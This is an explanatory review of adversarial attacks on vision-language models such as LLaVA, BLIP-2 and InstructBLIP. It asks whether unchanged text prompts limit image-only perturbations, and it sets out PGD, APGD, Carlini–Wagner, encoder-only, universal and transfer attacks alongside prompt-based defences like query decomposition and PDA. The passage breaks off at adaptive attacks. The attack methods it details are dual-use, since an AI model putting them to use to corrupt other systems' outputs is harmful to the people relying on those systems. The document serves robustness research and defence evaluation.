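# Whether a clean text stream protects vision-language models from image-only adversarial attacks

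## How vision-language models combine images and text, and what an image-only attack changes

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes an image and text together, or matches one to the other. Such models search photo collections, write captions and answer questions about pictures. As with other image-recognition systems, someone with access to the model can compute a very small change to an image, often invisible to the eye, that makes the output wrong. The altered image is called an adversarial example. An image-only attack changes the image and leaves the text as it was. This unchanged text, called clean text, may be a question, a context sentence, a passage, a caption to match or a list of class names. Whether it limits the damage depends first on where it enters the model and what information it carries.

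### Where the text enters

The simplest design is the dual encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced the best-known example, CLIP. It consists of two separate networks. A vision encoder turns the image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, a text encoder turns the text $t$ into a vector $g(t)$, and the score of the pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

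$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the scores of the $N$ true pairings and lowers the scores of the $N^2-N$ false ones. To classify a picture, the user writes out the class names as text ("a photo of a sheep") and takes the name with the highest score. To find a caption, the user ranks the available captions by the same score. In both uses, the model processes image and text separately until the final comparison. An image-only attack leaves the text vectors unchanged, but it can still move the image vector $f(x)$ away from the correct text vector and towards a wrong one.

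A captioning model generates a description of an image word by word. Its text input, if it has one, is a generic instruction such as "Describe this image in a short sentence". The specific details in the caption must therefore come from the image or from the language model's learned word associations.

Multimodal chat models take an image and a free-form question. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, presented, shows the basic pattern. CLIP's vision encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors $Z_v$. A trained matrix $W$, the projection layer, converts them into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors:

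$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The language model then receives $H_v$ in the same sequence as the words of the question, as if the image were extra words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a small multi-layer network instead of the single matrix, but its output enters the language model in the same way. The question does not affect $H_v$, because image and text first mix inside the language model.

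*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts a larger component, called a Querying Transformer or Q-Former, between the vision encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors of 768 numbers each. They draw information from the vision encoder's output through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one set of vectors take weighted averages of another. For one of the encoders used in the paper, this reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to those 32. A linear layer adapts the result, and the model places it in front of the text. BLIP-2 extracts image features the same way whatever the user asks. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) feeds the instruction to the Q-Former as well as to the language model, so the words interact with the queries and affect which image features the queries pick up.

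Captioning and chat models differ more in how they are used than in how they are built, since LLaVA and BLIP-2 write captions when the prompt asks for one. In all of these designs, the vision encoder processes the image before the model uses any text. Even in InstructBLIP, the instruction can only select from features that the encoder has already computed. If a perturbation has corrupted those features, clean text can at most change how much of the corruption reaches the answer.

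### Text as question and text as evidence

Text prompts differ in how much evidence they give about the answer. "What color is the plane?" limits the answer to colors but gives no hint which one is right. ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, supplies context with its questions, either in words or as an image, and Liu and colleagues put the written context into LLaVA's prompt along with the question. In one experiment in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) went further and inserted a one-sentence description of the correct object before asking the model to name it.

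A question and textual evidence could protect the model in different ways. A question may direct the model to something in the image that the attack left intact. For example, a perturbation computed to hide a sheep need not disturb the features that indicate sunset. Evidence may make the image unnecessary. The model then stays accurate because its answer no longer depends on the image, which is a weaker result than interpreting the image correctly despite the perturbation.

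Real prompts often ask a question and also give some information about the image. "Why is the cow lying down?" implies that there is a cow, and a list of class names rules out everything not on the list. Text in the prompt can also depend on the image. For datasets whose images contain writing, Dai and colleagues added the words found by optical character recognition to the prompt. Those words come from the same pixels the attacker controls, so they count as clean text only if the recognition software also withstands the altered image.

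### Computing the altered image

An attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that makes the model's error as large as possible while staying below a fixed size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem its standard form for image classifiers. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it for a model that also takes a prompt:

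$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,p,\,y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $p$ the prompt, $y$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L$ is the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the successive words of $y$, so a high loss means the correct answer is unlikely. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight levels. Formally, "image-only" means just that the attacker adds $\delta$ to $x$ and leaves $p$ unchanged.

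The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, since the attacker is raising the loss):

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, that is, the direction in which a small change to each value would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
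4. Project the result back: reset any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta;\,x^{k},\,p,\,y))\big)$$

In the milder of their two settings, Cui and colleagues ran 20 steps of 2/255 each, with a limit of 8/255 on the total change to any pixel value. A value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches that limit after four steps. The remaining steps let the attack revise the pattern as the gradient changes.

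PGD can fail if its step size is badly chosen, which makes a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces APGD, a variant that adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising. The user chooses only the number of iterations. If a model given clean text stays accurate under a weak attack, the reason may be the weakness of the attack rather than the text.

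The Carlini–Wagner attack, or CW, turns the problem around and looks for a small change that is just enough. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimize

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot h(x+\delta)$$

where the first term measures the size of the change, $h$ falls to zero or below once the classifier outputs the class the attacker wants, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. A margin parameter determines how decisively the wrong class must win. With the margin at zero, the attack has no reason to push further once the classification flips. PGD keeps pushing until its steps run out. A CW image that barely fools a vision encoder may therefore leave much of the original content in the encoder's vectors, and one should not read survival under CW as survival under PGD.

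Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. In an untargeted attack, the attacker seeks any wrong output by maximizing the loss on the correct answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output in advance and minimizes the loss on it. The target is one wrong label for a classifier but can be a whole sentence for a captioning or chat model, which is much harder to induce with a perturbation and does more harm when the attack succeeds.

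### What the attacker knows

A whole-model attack computes the gradient through the complete system, including the language model, so the attacker needs all of the system's parameters. The formula also includes the prompt $p$, which the attacker has to know or guess.

An encoder-only attack needs just the vision encoder, which is often a public copy of CLIP. To run one, Cui and colleagues scored each image by its cosine similarity to label texts such as "a photo of a sheep", then used PGD to raise the classification loss on the correct label. This takes much less compute than an attack through a large language model, and it doesn't use the question that the chat model will later receive.

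An attacker with access to neither can try a transfer attack, which means computing the altered image on a different model and hoping it also works on the target. Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker can train a substitute model for this purpose by querying the target.

Researchers call full access "white-box" and limited access "black-box", but they don't always use the terms in the same sense. In part of their work, Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of what the defender does to the image before the model receives it. Knowledge of the defense is separate from knowledge of the model, and an attack designed around a known defense is called an adaptive attack.

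### The scores

Retrieval studies report recall at 1, the share of images for which the top-ranked caption is correct. The usual test set, the COCO collection of everyday photographs, has five human captions per image, and any of the five counts as correct. To apply the measure to chat models, Cui and colleagues had the model write a caption, encoded it as a vector and looked for the nearest caption in the collection.

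The standard score for captions is CIDEr, which *CIDEr* (2014) defines as a measure of agreement with a set of human descriptions. It breaks each caption into runs of one to four words and gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, so "a red kite" counts for more than "there is a". It then averages the cosine similarity between the machine's caption and each human one. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) adopted a version that penalizes differences in length and multiplies the result by ten. An additional human caption scored 0.854 on this version against the five reference captions. Papers on vision-language models usually multiply the score by 100, which puts that human caption at about 85. CIDEr is not a percentage, and good models score above 100. A low score can mean either that the attacked model wrote gibberish or that it fluently described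 something else.

For questions about images, *VQA* (2015) introduced a score based on ten human answers per question:

$$\text{accuracy}=\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\,1\right)$$

An answer that two of the ten people gave earns two thirds of a point. Guessing can score well on this scale. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, reports that a system answering "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71% on those questions. A model under attack could keep a respectable score with no usable image, so the proper baseline is its no-image accuracy, its score from the questions alone.

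The attack success rate for a targeted attack is the share of attempts in which the model produces the output the attacker chose. For an untargeted attack, it is the share of attempts in which the output is wrong. The untargeted rate depends on whether it includes images the model already misread before the attack, since those need no perturbation.

### Why clean text might protect, and why it might not

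Clean text might protect the model because an image-only attacker cannot change it. If the text narrows the possible answers or supplies facts, the language model has reliable information to weigh against the corrupted image features. An attacker who targets only the image encoder also designs the attack without using the question, so it may damage features that aren't needed to answer it.

A plain question, however, contains no information about what the image shows. All of the model's information about the image comes through the encoder, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Li and colleagues used, gives the attacker 150,528 values to adjust. A whole-model attacker also computes the perturbation with the prompt in place, so the search finds one that works with that prompt. On this reasoning, a fixed prompt is another part of the system that the attacker already knows, like the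 weights.

Researchers have drawn four different conclusions:

- Clean text in the prompt protects, because questions and context let the model answer correctly despite corrupted image features.
- The altered image prevails, because a well-computed perturbation can produce the attacker's output whatever the accompanying text.
- The vision encoder and its training determine robustness, and the text in the prompt makes little difference.
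- Clean text helps mainly as a separate check, when the defender compares it with the image to detect or repair tampering.

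## The view that clean text protects: questions and context in the prompt

In a December 2023 study, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR the following year, Cui and colleagues found that three multimodal chat models could no longer describe an attacked image but still answered most questions about it. They credited the text in the prompt for this robustness. The models are now old, but the experiments are still worth examining closely because some of them vary the text while keeping the attack the same.

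### How the study worked

The three models were LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The last two use EVA-CLIP, a variant of CLIP's vision encoder. Cui and colleagues used encoder-only attacks throughout. The budget was 8/255 in the normal setting and 0.2 of the pixel range, or 51/255, in the strong setting, where the noise from PGD and APGD is plainly visible.

The attack pushed the image away from a text that depended on the task. For object classification and for VQA v2, a large set of questions about COCO photographs, the text was a label for the main object. For caption retrieval, the attack used the average of the vectors for the image's five human captions. ScienceQA and the other question sets have no such labels, so the researchers had LLaVA write a one-sentence caption of the unaltered image and pushed the image away from that caption.

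TextVQA questions are about writing in the image, and POPE questions are about whether a given object is present. LLaVA's scores under PGD, in percent, were as follows.

| Task | What the prompt adds | Clean image | Normal attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption retrieval | A generic instruction | 36.6 | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| Naming the main object | A generic question | 87.5 | 48.3 | 22.6 |
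| VQA v2 | A specific question | 78.4 | 64.4 | 51.2 |
| TextVQA | A specific question | 62.1 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| POPE | A yes/no question | 85.6 | 73.1 | 59.0 |
| ScienceQA | A question with answer options, often with context | 71.6 | 68.8 | 64.8 |

The damage from the same attack depends heavily on what the user asks. The most useful comparison is between naming the main object and answering VQA v2 questions, because both tasks use COCO photographs and the same attack procedure, and CLIP's own accuracy falls from 89.2% to 31.0% in both. LLaVA loses 45% of its accuracy when asked for the main object but only 18% on the VQA v2 questions. The gap is wider for BLIP-2 (67% against 24%) and InstructBLIP (77% against 26%).

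The table also makes the question sets look more robust than they are, because scores can fall further on some tasks than on others. A model that guesses will almost never retrieve the right caption from a large collection, but it will get about half of POPE's yes/no questions right. InstructBLIP's 52.2% on POPE under strong PGD is therefore close to total failure, although it is still 63% of the clean score. The paper's text also slightly understates the loss on ScienceQA. It gives a figure below 7% for all three models, but InstructBLIP's score falls from 45.1% to 40.7% under normal PGD, a relative loss of about 10%.

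Models can also stay accurate under attack for reasons unrelated to the text. The CW attack, in its normal setting, cut CLIP's accuracy at matching images to captions from 63.3% to 13.9%, but LLaVA's caption retrieval fell only from 36.6% to 33.0%. LLaVA's prompt was only a generic instruction, so the text can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the attack corrupts the single summary vector that CLIP compares with text, while LLaVA passes its language model a grid of feature vectors, many of which may still be usable. On ScienceQA, all three models scored almost the same under CW as on clean images, but this is weak evidence that the text protected them, since much of the image information probably survived the attack.

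### Whether an attack spares the rest of the image

Cui and colleagues offered two conjectures to explain why models can still answer questions about attacked images. The first is that an attack mainly damages what it targets. A perturbation computed against the label "sheep" should spoil answers about the sheep but do less harm to answers about the weather.

Their examples fit this idea. After a strong APGD attack on a photograph of a white cockatoo, LLaVA described the image as a painting of a forest with strange creatures and identified the animal as a human, but it still correctly said that the animal was white. Asked how one could tell that this was a tropical location, it correctly answered "Palm trees". But the question already states that the location is tropical, and palm trees are the obvious guess even without the picture. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in a similar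 case, in which LLaVA explained that a cow was lying down because it was resting.

They also broke down the VQA v2 results by the opening words of the question. LLaVA's score fell most on questions beginning with phrases such as "what animal", "what room" and "what color", and much less on those beginning with "is", "has" or "can". The researchers think the second group mostly asks about peripheral aspects of the scene, and conclude that models are robust when the question doesn't concern the attacked object.

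This breakdown is weaker support than it looks, because it does not separate the topic of a question from the form of its answer. "Is the cow lying down?" is a yes/no question about the main object, while "What color is the sky?" is an open question about the background. Questions that begin with "is" or "has" tend to have yes/no answers, so a model that gets no information from the image will still answer many of them correctly, but it will seldom guess the right animal. A proper test would keep the form of the question fixed and vary only whether it concerns the attacked object.

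There is also evidence that attacking one object damages the model's answers about the rest of the image. *Replace-then-Perturb* (2024), which proposes a more precise kind of targeted attack, gives an example in which the attacker wants the model to see a safety helmet in place of the number 31. A standard attack, which pushes the encoder's output towards the word "helmet", produced the desired answer about the object but also made the model fail a question about which part of a person was visible. A few chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but it is probably not rare, since the perturbation covers every pixel and nothing in a standard attack's objective protects the background.

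A model may still answer other questions about an image altered for one question, but this is better explained by what the attacker targeted than by a property of the model. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) start from the same observation in *QAVA*, build an attack for questions not known in advance, and report results comparable to those of attacks on a known question. An attack confined to the vision encoder can also work across questions. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that a single perturbation, aimed at the encoder's internal layers, cut LLaVA-1.5's score from 80.0 to 0.3 on VQA v2 and from 73.4 to 0.7 on ScienceQA. Older universal perturbations, which target the encoder's output vectors, left both scores at about 70 or above. A score of 0.7 on multiple-choice questions is far below chance,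 so the model can no longer have been giving usable answers, even though every question was intact.

### A sentence describing the right answer

The second conjecture is that text protects by supplying information. If the language model can work out the answer from the words, ruining the image does little harm. ScienceQA is the natural example, because its prompts often contain enough information to answer without the image. Cui and colleagues note this, and put the word "robustness" in quotation marks when they discuss the dataset.

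A clean question and context in the prompt limit the damage from an altered image only while the language model can still use them. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked ScienceQA images through the whole model with a perturbation budget of 16/255. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 1.1% with the text unchanged.

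To test the conjecture directly, Cui and colleagues returned to the task of naming the main object. They had LLaVA write a general one-sentence description of each object class, then added the sentence for the correct class to the prompt without changing anything else.

| Model | Attack | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 87.5 | 93.7 |
| LLaVA | Normal PGD | 48.3 | 73.6 |
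| LLaVA | Strong PGD | 22.6 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA | Strong APGD | 8.1 | 37.7 |
| BLIP-2 | Normal PGD | 28.6 | 87.5 |
| InstructBLIP | Normal PGD | 21.1 | 66.9 |

The gains are large for every model. LLaVA regains about 25 points under normal PGD, and BLIP-2 regains nearly 60. The researchers suggest that the sentence may help the language model recover the object's attributes from the corrupted features and match them to the right object.

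The row for strong APGD is evidence against this view. The added sentence raises accuracy by almost 30 points, but LLaVA still names the wrong object in more than six images out of ten, even though its prompt describes the right one. Accuracy with the same prompt is 93.7% on unaltered images, so the 56-point difference is due entirely to the altered image. A strong enough perturbation can therefore override clean, helpful text, even in the experiment that gives the best evidence for the protective effect. The budget was large and the noise visible, so the result doesn't show that a subtle perturbation would do the same.

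The main objection is that the sentence in the prompt describes the correct answer, so whoever wrote it must already have known what was in the image. The experiment does show that a model can use true information from the text when the image misleads it, but a person who has that information has little need to ask. The model may also simply be repeating the object that the sentence describes, without recovering anything from the image. BLIP-2's accuracy under strong APGD even rises slightly above its clean score, which fits repetition better than recovery of visual detail.

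The added-context experiment lacks two controls that would have helped to tell these possibilities apart. One is a prompt describing the wrong object. If it shifted the answer just as strongly, the added text would be steering the model and would protect it only when the text was true. The other is a blank image with the correct sentence, which would measure how much the sentence alone affects the answer.

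Cui and colleagues see a use for such context in searching manipulated images for a particular thing, such as an illicit object. In that case the operator knows what to look for, but not whether it is present. A description that makes the model more likely to report the object would presumably increase false alarms as well as detections. The researchers acknowledge that the correct context is usually unknown. To get around this, they propose query decomposition, which means asking the model about each candidate object in turn.

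They also try to explain why the sentence helped LLaVA less than the other two models. They suggest that LLaVA keeps image and text separate until both reach the language model, whereas the Q-Former in the BLIP models blends the two and may let the text outweigh the image. This could hold for InstructBLIP, which feeds the instruction to its Q-Former, but it can't explain why BLIP-2 gained the most from the sentence, even though its Q-Former never receives the prompt.

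### Text that does not give the answer away

Later studies offer some evidence on what clean text does when it doesn't contain the answer. In the simplest case, the text is just a question. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD through two whole models on 500 items from VQA v2, leaving the questions unchanged. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 42.8% to 33.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision, a newer model from Meta. These modest losses appear to support the protective view.

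The attack was probably too weak to support that conclusion. Llama's accuracy rose again as the budget grew, from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a thorough attack should do at least as well with it. Sampling error of three or four points could account for part of the rise. The scoring was also generous, counting an answer as correct if it contained a human answer or formed part of one. Llama's score on clean images was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own setup.

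A stronger attack on the same size of LLaVA produced a different result. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) used 100 iterations of APGD at 8/255, again with a clean question, and accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 75.4% to 33.6%.

The same researchers then tried adding text with no information about the image. For captioning, the original prompt was "Provide a short caption for this image." They put one of several things in front of it and measured the CIDEr score of the smaller LLaVA-7B on attacked COCO images:

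| Text added to the prompt | Clean images | Images attacked with APGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119.0 | 12.5 |
| A warning that the image could be adversarially perturbed | 112.8 | 91.5 |
| A statement that the image is adversarially perturbed | 64.1 | 54.1 |
| An unrelated sentence about clouds over a city | 108.0 | 88.5 |
| A string of random characters | 120.9 | 94.6 |

The random string worked best, raising the score from near collapse to about four fifths of the clean score without lowering it on clean images. Rewording the question had a similar but smaller effect on VQA v2, raising LLaVA-7B's accuracy under attack from 26.7% to 48.8%. Cui and colleagues added context from the image, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that a defender doesn't need to. They suggest that models attend more to their inputs when those inputs are hard to relate to each other.

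A simpler explanation is that the prompt no longer matched the attack. The researchers appear to have computed each altered image with the original prompt and then shown it to the model with a different one. A perturbation fitted closely to one prompt may fail with another, whatever the new words mean, which would explain why gibberish works as well as a warning. The protection would then last only until the attacker learns the new prompt or computes an image that works with many prompts.

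Malik and colleagues repeated the captioning test in 2026 with the same four kinds of added text and a stronger attack at the same budget. Their version of APGD uses several reference captions as targets, sets aside the images on which the model has already failed, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision. The added text gave a LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder only marginal gains against this attack, so the 2024 gains depended on a weaker attack. The ordinary question in the prompt also gave no measurable protection on VQA v2, where the stronger attack reduced the same model's score from 75.5% to zero.

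Malik and colleagues did get some further improvement from added text in models with a robust vision encoder, one trained on adversarial images. Under attack, the image features in those models still carry much of the original content, which the prompt can help the model use.

None of these additions gives the model information about the scene, so they don't show whether partial but true details, such as where a photograph was taken, would help against a strong attack. Defenders who don't know the answer also have other options. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) paraphrases the question, splits it into parts and combines the answers, and reports consistent gains against several kinds of image attack.

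## Splitting and rephrasing the question as a defence

A defender who doesn't know what an image shows can still choose how to ask about it. They can ask about each possible answer separately, or ask the same question in many ways and take a vote. Neither method reveals the correct answer in the prompt, so any gain must come from information that survives in the image or from the language model's guesses.

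### One question for each candidate

Cui and colleagues designed query decomposition for classifying images when the list of possible classes is fixed. It has three steps:

1. For each class on the list, ask the model whether that object is present, and include a one-sentence description of the class in the prompt.
2. Read the model's confidence from the final layer of the language model.
3. Return the class with the most confident "yes".

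In the researchers' earlier test, only the correct class had a description, which revealed the answer. Here every candidate class has one. The system can process all the questions in parallel, but the number of questions grows with the number of candidates.

The test used LLaVA and 20 classes per image, the correct one and 19 drawn at random. The images came from COCO and from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The "plain" rows give accuracy, in percent, without decomposition or descriptions.

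| Dataset | Method | Clean | Normal PGD | Strong PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Plain | 87.5 | 48.3 | 22.6 |
| COCO | Query decomposition | 98.4 | 65.3 | 35.9 |
| ImageNet | Plain | 28.1 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet | Query decomposition | 90.6 | 58.5 | 30.0 |

The plain model appears to have had a harder task than the model using query decomposition. Its COCO scores are identical to those from the earlier experiment, in which LLaVA named the main object freely and the researchers matched its answer to the closest class label. Cui and colleagues mention the 20-class lists only for query decomposition. COCO has 80 classes and the usual ImageNet test has 1,000, so decomposition removed most of the wrong answers before the model processed the image. On ImageNet, accuracy more than tripled even without an attack, and that gain is unrelated to robustness.

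A short list of classes also weakens the attack. An untargeted perturbation often moves an image towards a similar class, such as another breed of dog. If the list's 19 wrong classes are drawn at random from ImageNet's other 999, any particular wrong class has only about a 2% chance of being included. For COCO, the chance is 24%. When the class that the altered image now resembles is not on the list, the model may choose the correct class for lack of a closer match.

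A fair baseline would give the plain model the same 20 names in a single question. Without it, one can't tell how much of the gain comes from the short list, the yes/no format or the descriptions. The experiment does show that a good deal of image information survives the normal attack, since guessing among 20 classes would score 5%.

### Paraphrase, decompose, vote

PDA, which Xu and colleagues published in April 2026, works for open-ended questions and captioning as well as classification. It needs only the model's written answers, so a defender can use it with a commercial model whose internals are hidden. A separate language model, GPT-4.1-mini by default, prepares the questions without access to the image, so the perturbation can't affect them.

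1. **Paraphrase.** The language model rewrites the question in five ways, keeping names, quantities and negations.
2. **Decompose.** It splits each version into three "atomic" questions, each about one visible fact. Its instructions call for overlapping questions that check each other, and for descriptions in place of nouns, such as "long-necked animal" for "giraffe". "Is this rice noodle soup?" might become questions about whether there are thin strands, whether there is broth and what color the noodles are.
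3. **Aggregate.** The vision-language model answers all 15 questions. The language model turns each group of three answers into one, and the majority of the five results wins.

In symbols, the final answer is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\big[g(a_{i1},a_{i2},a_{i3})=y\big],\qquad a_{ij}=f(x+\delta;\,s_{ij})$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th atomic question from the $i$-th paraphrase, $f$ is the vision-language model and $g$ is the step that combines three answers into one.

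In one of the paper's examples, the model must decide whether a photograph mainly shows a T-shirt or jeans, and the altered image makes it choose jeans. PDA replaces this question with others about the most prominent item, the region of the body and the type of garment, and the vote selects the T-shirt.

PDA-PV, a variant that uses less computation, skips the decomposition and rewrites the options. "Jeans or T-shirt" becomes "lower body wear or upper body wear", "pants or shirt", and "leg area or chest area". The first option always corresponds to jeans, so the system can count votes by position. A perturbation that makes the model prefer the word "jeans" may have less effect on "leg area". If three of five rewritten questions favor the second option, the system answers "T-shirt", even if the model answers the original question differently. However, if the model tends to pick the first option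 when it is unsure, the fixed order means that this bias affects every vote in the same direction.

The idea comes from randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the result, because the noise goes into the same input that the attacker alters. PDA varies the text and leaves the attacked image unchanged, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

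Two earlier methods used smoothing to defend text-only language models against prompts written to get around safety training. SmoothLLM makes random changes to the characters of a prompt, and SemanticSmooth paraphrases or summarizes it. Xu and colleagues used both as baselines, with ten versions of each question.

### How much PDA gains

The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B under PGD with a budget of 2/255. ImageNet-D is a set of synthetic object images. TeCoA and FARE are robust versions of CLIP's vision encoder. Scores are percentages, and a dash marks a score missing from the paper.

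| Defense | VQA v2, clean | VQA v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 |
| SmoothLLM (best of three versions) | 86.4 | 45.4 | 63.2 | 26.1 |
| SemanticSmooth (paraphrasing) | 85.0 | 45.2 | 63.8 | 27.6 |
| Self-consistency | – | 49 | – | 32 |
| Chain of thought | – | 51 | – | 53 |
| JPEG compression of the image | – | 68 | – | 51 |
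| TeCoA | 78.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

On VQA v2, PDA does better than both robust encoders without reducing clean accuracy. It is less useful for captions. The attack lowered LLaVA's CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption matches its image, from 0.858 to 0.753. PDA raised it only to 0.774, while FARE reached 0.806.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and self-consistency samples several answers to the same question and takes a vote. Xu and colleagues argue that neither can restore visual evidence the attack has distorted, whereas new questions can draw on evidence that is still intact. The VQA v2 scores fit this explanation, but on ImageNet-D chain of thought came within four points of PDA.

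The ImageNet-D scores should also be compared with chance. The T-shirt example comes from this dataset and has two options, and pairwise checks reportedly dominate there. If the other questions also have two options, random answers would score 50%. The undefended model scores about 25% because the attack reliably pushes it to the wrong option. A defense that only scrambled the answers would therefore gain about 25 points, and PDA's 57.0% would be only 7 points above chance.

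Xu and colleagues also tested commercial models, using images altered to fool LLaVA. On VQA v2, PDA raised accuracy from 81% to 90% for GPT-5, from 82% to 88% for Claude and from 76% to 86% for Gemini. They give no scores for these models on unaltered images, so it isn't clear that the transferred attack lowered their accuracy. PDA can improve answers without an attack, as it did for LLaVA on clean ImageNet-D images, and the same may have happened here.

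The full method took 15.5 seconds per ImageNet-D image with LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defense. PDA-PV took 5.5 seconds, and on the smaller LLaVA it scored 57.0% on attacked ImageNet-D images, the same as the full method. It was much weaker on VQA v2, at 58.4%.

The helper model can also introduce errors. Ovis2, another open model, scored 88.0% on attacked VQA v2 images without a defence. With Llama-3.1-8B as the helper, its score fell to 61.2%.

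### Whether the damage depends on the wording

The model receives the same altered image with all 15 atomic questions, so LLaVA answers them all from the same image features. Asking again can help only if those features still contain the right information and the attack has interfered with how the model uses it for one particular question. If the perturbation has made the features resemble those of jeans, the answers about the leg area and the type of garment should also indicate jeans, and the vote will give the wrong answer.

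There is good evidence that ordinary attacks depend on the wording. For CLIP-type models, *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that an attack's strength depends on the prompt used to compute it. The rewording experiments by Bhagwatkar and colleagues allow a more exact comparison because they include an attack that takes one gradient step. The scores below are for LLaVA-7B on VQA v2 at 8/255. A language model wrote the reworded questions.

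| Question | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 100 steps | APGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | 57.2 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| Rephrased | 68.3 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Rewritten with a possible attack in mind | 69.8 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Made longer | 57.1 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 42.2 |

With the original question, 100 steps of PGD do far more damage than one step, but almost no more once the question changes. Nearly all of the damage added by the extra 99 steps is therefore specific to the original wording. APGD also loses much of its effect, but keeps more of it than PGD does. Rewording thus defends against an attacker who has prepared for one exact question, although making the question longer lowers performance on clean images by 13 points.

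The larger LLaVA-13B shows the same pattern in captioning. Its CIDEr score under APGD was 7.0 with the original prompt and above 110 with any of the four additions, including the random string, compared with 123.7 on clean images. But an attacker can build an image to work with many wordings, and *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) reports that such images carry over to other prompts much better than ordinary adversarial images.

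The PDA experiments give some evidence that wording matters less than the method assumes. SemanticSmooth also paraphrases the question and takes a vote, yet it gained less than one point on VQA v2. Paraphrasing evidently did little against this attack, so most of PDA's gain there probably comes from the decomposition or from the language model that combines the answers. That model could be filling gaps with plausible guesses. Running PDA with blank images would show how often it can do so.

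Adding more paraphrases doesn't help much. With a PDA variant that omits decomposition, LLaVA's accuracy on attacked ImageNet-D images was 49.2% with three paraphrases, 53.2% with five and 52.2% with nine. Xu and colleagues attribute this to longer prompts and noisier paraphrases. Another likely reason is that the errors aren't independent, because they all come from the same image. If they were independent, and each paraphrase gave the right answer to a two-way question 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right 65% of the time with three paraphrases and 73% with nine.

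The encoder-only attack tested against query decomposition never used the question, so rewording the question could not disrupt the attack. Query decomposition still lost a third of its accuracy on both datasets under the normal attack, even though the short list of classes made the task easier.

### Attacks designed with PDA in mind

The 75.4% on VQA v2 comes from an attack computed on a single version of the question. For TeCoA and FARE, by contrast, the robust encoder is part of the model under attack. Xu and colleagues recognize that ordinary PGD may be poorly matched to their defense, and they also tried adaptive attacks. These look for one perturbation that works on average over PDA's random choices:

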